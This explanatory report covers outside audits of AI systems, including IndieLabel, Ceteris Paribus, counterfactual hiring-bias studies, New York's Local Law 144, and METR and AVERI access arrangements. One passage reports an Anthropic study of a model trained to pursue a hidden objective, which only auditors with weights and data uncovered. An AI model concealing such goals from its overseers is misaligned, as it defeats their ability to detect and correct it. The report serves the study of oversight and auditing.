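The Stanford researchers later released IndieLabel to the public with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which runs the AI Vulnerability Database, a collection of reported faults in AI systems. Lam, Pan and colleagues explain in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that users can send their reports straight to the database. Each example in a report includes the comment, Perspective's score and the user's predicted rating. The user chooses which examples to include, but the user rating a developer sees is the program's prediction.

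The public version loads saved Perspective scores from a file rather than sending comments to the live service. It can therefore keep running after Perspective closes, but its reports describe the service as it was when the scores were saved, so a user cannot check whether Google has since fixed a fault. The database's page on the software-sharing site Hugging Face, under the name AVID, lists the app as "sleeping" (idle), with a date of April 2025.

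A report also has to make sense to the people who could fix the system. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) found that AI practitioners struggled to turn users' reports into workable changes. If a user reports only that Perspective is "too sensitive", a developer still needs to know which comments and groups are affected, and how often. WeAudit, a 2025 platform, addresses this problem with a process designed for both the users who look for harms and the practitioners who receive their reports.

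Who takes part in an audit also matters. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which designed auditing tools with educators in Hawai'i, points out that practitioners often recruit user auditors through general crowdworking sites, and that researchers have paid less attention to tools for particular communities. *MonitrLLM* (2026) starts with the community, collecting people's everyday exchanges with language models and their own accounts of what they wanted and whether they got it.

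### Ceteris Paribus

The name *Ceteris Paribus*, Latin for "other things equal", refers to the logic of a counterfactual pair. An auditor might ask a language model to write a reference for "a Muslim nurse" and then for "a Christian nurse", keeping every other word the same. If the second reference is regularly warmer, the change of religion must have caused the difference.

"Regularly" is important because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. One warm reference and one cool one might differ by chance, so the auditor should give the model each version of the prompt many times. It can also be hard to keep other things equal, because a first name may suggest a person's age or social class as well as their race. And some differences are correct. For example, advice about cancer screening should not be identical for men and women.

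According to the team's summary on Stanford HAI's page of finalists, the auditor gives Ceteris Paribus a topic and a list of protected groups. The tool then generates examples of the language model discriminating against those groups, without using existing data. CounterGen, another finalist, produced variations of text that the user supplied. Ceteris Paribus periodically prompts the auditor to select interesting examples and cross out irrelevant ones, then looks for more of the first kind and fewer of the second. Other features identify broad trends across the individual examples.

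This could suit a housing lawyer who knows how landlords discriminate but cannot write code. The lawyer would recognise a revealing example, and the software would produce hundreds of variations on it.

The team does not appear to have published a paper, code or a working demonstration, so the public record is its four-paragraph summary, though the jury presumably saw more. The summary gives no results and doesn't name any language model that the team tested. It also doesn't explain how the tool does the hardest part of the job, deciding that an answer is discriminatory before showing it to the auditor. The team promises that automation will leave the landscape of discrimination "exhaustively explored", but a search that follows one person's choices will tend to stay near the examples that person liked.

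### Finding examples and estimating rates

A steered search can prove that a model discriminates but cannot show how often. Suppose there are 10,000 possible pairs of questions about renting a flat. Model A discriminates on 100 of them and Model B on 3,000. In both cases the tool learns what the auditor is looking for, and most of the 50 examples on the last screen show discrimination.

| | Model A | Model B |
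|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pairs with a discriminatory answer | 100 | 3,000 |
| Bad examples on the last screen of 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Bad examples expected in a random sample of 200 | 2 | 60 |

The 40 bad examples are real, and an auditor could fairly publish them as proof that either model discriminates. But the 80 per cent figure measures how often the search succeeded. The models' true rates are 1 per cent and 30 per cent, and the auditor can't tell from the screen which model has which rate.

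Random sampling, by contrast, can miss rare faults. A sample of 200 pairs would miss Model A's fault about 13 per cent of the time, and would almost certainly miss a fault that affected one pair in 10,000. An auditor can use both methods, first searching for a kind of question that causes trouble, then drawing a new random sample of such questions to measure how often they do.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, measured the effect of race and gender across a whole pool of applicants. They used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs at a large public school district in Texas, and analyzed the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview. They first compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to receive the highest score,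 but the pattern reversed when the researchers lowered the cutoff by one point. The estimates were imprecise, and this kind of comparison cannot separate bias from real differences in qualifications.

They therefore ran a correspondence experiment, the software equivalent of sending out matched CVs. They changed names, titles and pronouns to make eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large, diverse Texas universities, since a women's college or a historically Black one could have revealed the applicant's gender or race. Eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated the resulting 6,408 applications from 1 to 5.

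The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones, though the gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. Gaebler and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with reworded instructions, with CVs alone, with a reminder of anti-discrimination guidance, and with the Texas district replaced by a mostly white one in West Virginia. The pattern persisted each time. An auditor who searched only for bias against women and minorities could have missed it.

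These figures apply to one pool of teachers and one set of instructions. As far as the researchers knew, the school district did not use algorithms to evaluate applicants, so they were testing a plausible hiring tool, not a deployed one. Other studies have found differences in the opposite direction. Swapping names can also miss indirect discrimination. A program that deletes every name before scoring will pass the test perfectly, yet the researchers found that language models could often infer race and gender from what remained.

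*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) offers a more general way to estimate a rate. The auditor defines a distribution of prompts (a rule for generating them at random) and draws sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. The resulting certificate gives upper and lower limits, at a high level of confidence, on the probability that the model's answers to such a set are unbiased. If an auditor drew 100 sets and found unbiased answers to 92, a standard calculation would put the true probability between about 85 and 96 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

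The limits apply only to prompts the rule can produce, but these include prompts the auditor never tried, which hand-picked examples cannot cover. A certificate based on requests for job references, for example, gives no assurance about rental applications. The certificate is also only as reliable as the method used to decide which answers are biased.

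## Whether outside auditors mainly lacked tools

In the article that launched the challenge, Marietje Schaake and Jack Clark wrote of "an urgent need for better tools" to test AI systems. Their argument, which Stanford HAI published in July 2022, rests on four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot check what companies claim about their AI systems.
2. Better tools would let them check.
3. Those tools can detect illegal discrimination.
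4. When somebody detects discrimination, somebody corrects it.

Schaake and Clark argued that tools were needed and largely assumed that the problems audits found would be corrected. They expected audits to discourage false claims, push companies to compete on accuracy, and let governments set goals for AI without dictating the methods, all of which depend on somebody acting on an audit's results.

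The organizers' evidence that outsiders could not check AI systems was mostly about secrecy, since companies keep their code and training data private. But the organizers also cited graduate researchers who had already found significant bias in facial recognition systems that private companies were using. It would be fairer to say that outsiders can check some systems with a great deal of work. A good tool reduces that work, but it can't give outsiders access to a system that a company keeps closed.

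### The tools auditors already had

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, compared the available audit tools with what auditors wanted. Stanford had named one co-author, Deborah Raji, as a juror for the challenge. The team began searching for tools in August 2022, a month after the challenge opened, and had collected 390 by September 2023, including checklists and guidebooks as well as software. It also held 27 interviews with 35 people who conduct audits or build tools for them, at 24 organisations including technology companies, newsrooms, universities and government agencies.

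The team sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit. The last column below shows where the four winners fit, based on what each does.

| Stage | What the tools help an auditor do | Tools | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms worth investigating | 43 | End-User Audits, Ceteris Paribus |
| Standards | Decide what to measure a system against | 184 | HateCheck, in part |
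| Transparency infrastructure | Use access that the company provides | 12 | None |
| Data collection | Gather evidence independently of the company | 42 | None |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain what the system does | 116 | All four |
| Audit communication | Explain the results to other people | 2 | End-User Audits, AuditBot |
| Advocacy | Campaign for a remedy | 13 | None |

These counts come from the running text of the study, which elsewhere gives slightly higher figures for most stages. The counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages.

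There are 300 tools for standards and performance analysis, about five times as many as for harms discovery, communication and advocacy combined. On these figures, the jury gave its awards to tools for a stage that already had many, although two of the four winners also help people find harms that nobody had thought to test for. None of the winners helps an auditor gain access to a closed system or put pressure on its owner.

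Auditors had many tools, but not necessarily good ones. Of the standards tools, 75 were statements of principle and 41 were checklists or similar self-assessments, and only 8 per cent of the whole group included code or data. Several of the auditors distrusted popular performance tools. One at a start-up said of some methods, "I'm still not convinced of the validity". This supports Schaake and Clark's call for better tools, not simply more of them. HateCheck's functional tests, for example, improved on a single accuracy score.

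But the auditors' other complaints were about problems that a better test would not fix. For one government auditor, 90 per cent of the work was finding out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, and the researchers found no tool designed to help with that. They also found no public registry of audit reports. In an earlier survey they cite, more than 65 per cent of audit practitioners said they lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time.

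Ojewale and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own professional networks and searched mainly in English, so the study describes North American and European auditing. The number of tools of each type also can't show which shortage does the most harm, since one good registry might be enough for everybody, while each kind of AI system needs its own tests. Still, both the interviews and the counts indicate that measurement was only part of the problem.

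### What an auditor can learn from outside

Black-box tests can show that a system treats two groups differently, but not why. They also don't show how people use the system's output. One employer may automatically reject every applicant who scores below 60, while another using the same program barely looks at the score.

Some faults are very hard to find this way. For the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue an objective that they kept secret, then asked four teams to discover it. Three teams could study the training data and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and all three succeeded. The fourth team had only API access and failed. One team is a very small sample, and the researchers hid the objective on purpose, whereas someone auditing hiring software for sex discrimination knows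 what to look for.

All four winning tools could work without the audited company's cooperation, which is the best evidence that outsiders can audit without inside access. Some auditors prefer to work that way. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that "inside access can actually be a trap", because the view from inside is limited and the outputs are what affect people's lives. An auditor from a civil society group complained that companies usually let in only people willing to praise the technology. Companies that vet applicants for API access may also ask what they intend to test, which gives the companies time to prepare.

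Auditors working without a company's cooperation still need a way to query its system. HateCheck, AuditBot and IndieLabel all examined services that Google had chosen to open to outside software. A tenant rejected by a screening program can't send it a thousand invented applications to see what it does. Companies can also withdraw access or charge more for it, as Reddit and Twitter did with their APIs.

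One drawback of closer access is that the company may control what the auditor publishes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, used internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

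METR had kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where information is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

The access did make METR's criticism better informed. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the company's August report along with other internal data. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have found it much harder to make that objection. METR also published the objection, which is some evidence against the worry that companies give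 access only to reviewers who will praise them.

To investigate discrimination, auditors often most need access to test the system people actually face, and they can do a lot with that access without seeing any code. Claims about a model's hidden aims, or about how fast a company's research is moving, require evidence from inside the company.

### A measured difference and an illegal one

The challenge was to build tools that detect illegal discrimination, but software can only measure differences. Whether a difference is illegal depends on which law applies, whether it protects the group and whether the organisation has a good enough reason for the difference. Schaake and Clark recognised part of this difficulty when they wrote that what is acceptable in one setting might not be in another.

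The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, shows that a statistic can justify an investigation without settling whether a hiring program is lawful. An investigator divides the selection rate of the less successful group by that of the more successful one, and treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. If a program recommends 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. This isn't proof of discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that the program measures something the job requires. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove the program lawful either. The ratio also varies a lot by chance when the numbers are small. If the program recommends 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, and recommending one more woman would raise it to 0.8.

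Algorithm Audit, a non-governmental organisation and finalist, built the legal and moral judgement into its method. Its tool uses clustering, which groups similar cases without anyone defining the groups in advance. The auditor then looks for groups that the system treats differently. For instance, a program that flags disinformation might wrongly flag 20 per cent of posts from new accounts with few followers and a certain writing style, compared with 8 per cent of other posts. Together those traits could stand in for ethnicity, as postcodes can in lending, and a test that compares only groups chosen in advance would miss this.

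The team tried the method on a disinformation classifier built on the language model BERT. According to Stanford HAI's page of finalists, the team turned the scan's results into questions for a commission of four academic experts on fair AI and two civil society organisations that worked on detecting disinformation. The commission saw a low risk of discrimination through such stand-in traits and judged that the differences the scan had found could be justified under certain conditions.

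An auditor who had stopped after the scan might have reported those differences as bias. But a different six commissioners might have reached another conclusion, and the commissioners' opinion does not bind a court. Anyone with the data can run the scan again, but the judgement can't be automated in the same way. This division of labour is still useful for a regulator, because the software finds the differences that need explaining and people with the right knowledge decide whether the explanation is good enough.

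### New York's test of compulsory audits

New York City has tried to make hiring fairer by requiring audits. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce on 5 July 2023, covers software that screens applicants for jobs or employees for promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such software only if the software has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified the candidates.

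The law requires an independent auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. This involves little more than dividing one selection rate by another, so the law is a good test of what happens when measuring is easy.

Later that year, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), they found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Only 11 employers had published both.

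The low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a conclusion reached in another way, so two employers can use the same program and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails said it did not. Others may have used no such software, or sent their notices by email. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer's silence is lawful.

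Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which looked surprisingly good. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, scored below 0.8. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the researchers could not establish why.

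Employers have a reason to keep a bad result private, because a published ratio could become evidence in a federal discrimination lawsuit. Local Law 144 itself sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the software. The maximum fine for breaking the city's law is $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $547,500 over a year, but a discrimination case can cost far more.

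Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller of the law's first two years. The city department responsible for the law had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department.

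The department had the same documents as the Comptroller, but it did not use its official workbook for checking them or consult the city's own technology office. Better audit software would not have solved either problem. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the hiring tools.

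New York's experience is evidence against the design of its law more than against audits in general. A pass mark, a central register of reports and a power to inspect employers would each fix a weakness in it. Publicity can also bring change without a law. Ojewale and colleagues point out that early outside audits of facial recognition and criminal risk scores contributed to campaigns and sometimes led to changes in the systems. But those auditors chose their own targets and published their findings, while in New York the employer hires the auditor and, in practice, often decides whether anyone sees the result.

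### Legal risks for outside auditors

Auditors who collect evidence without permission can get into legal trouble. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a tool that let users donate data about the adverts they saw. Facebook at first suggested that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, but dropped that explanation after the commission called it inaccurate.

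American auditors also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorised access to computers and has no clear exemption for public-interest research. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that the amount of legal work needed to launch even one tool was "insane". The journalist preferred an exemption from the act to the official data access promised under European law, saying that platforms had always found ways to make such access useless for serious investigation.

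*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that researchers report flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules of conduct. AI companies would run programmes for receiving the reports and promise not to take legal action against people who followed the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to every company it affected, since the same flaw can appear in several models. IndieLabel's link to a public database of AI faults was an early step in this direction. These measures would protect auditors and get their findings to the right people, but a promise not to sue does not oblige a company to open a closed system or repair a fault.

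### Outside audits of the most capable models

By 2026 much of the debate about outside audits had moved from discrimination to severe risks from the most capable AI models. That January Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), arguing that AI companies should not evaluate their own work (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that the institute aimed to make outside audits of such companies "effective and universal". These audits would check the companies' claims about safety and security, and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards.

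AVERI's work with Google DeepMind addressed the need to keep both test questions and model weights secret. An evaluator who tests a model through the company's API reveals the questions to the company, which could then train on them, much as a developer could train on HateCheck. The alternative is for the company to hand over the model's weights, which are among its most valuable property. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the partners' method keeps both secret by running the model on the questions inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read.

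*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trial in August. William Isaac was named a juror when the Stanford challenge opened. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, on unused questions from a safety test run by MLCommons. Both sides had to approve the code before the encrypted questions and weights entered the enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

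The trial still required some trust in Google. The partners could not inspect all of the code, and Google's own services helped to verify what was running in the enclave. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, and the partners published no safety score. The method makes it harder to prepare a model for the test, but the evaluator still sees only the model's answers, as with an ordinary API. It would not have given the fourth team in Anthropic's experiment the weights or training data that the other teams had.

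Auditors' independence also depends on who pays and chooses them. AVERI took no payment for the trial. It refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives, but accepts free use of models from several of those companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Brundage has suggested that the industry could pay into a common fund, or that companies could pay for an audit without selecting the auditor. Either arrangement would weaken the auditor's incentive to please the company, if someone independent chose the auditor.

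Companies still mostly choose their own auditors. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries. If the developers also select their auditors, the law will have one of the same weaknesses as New York's hiring law.

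In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for legislation that would require outside testing and put evaluators inside the leading AI companies. His plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would also let the government block risky training. New York's Local Law 144 does not give the city a similar power to block a hiring program that fails the four-fifths rule.
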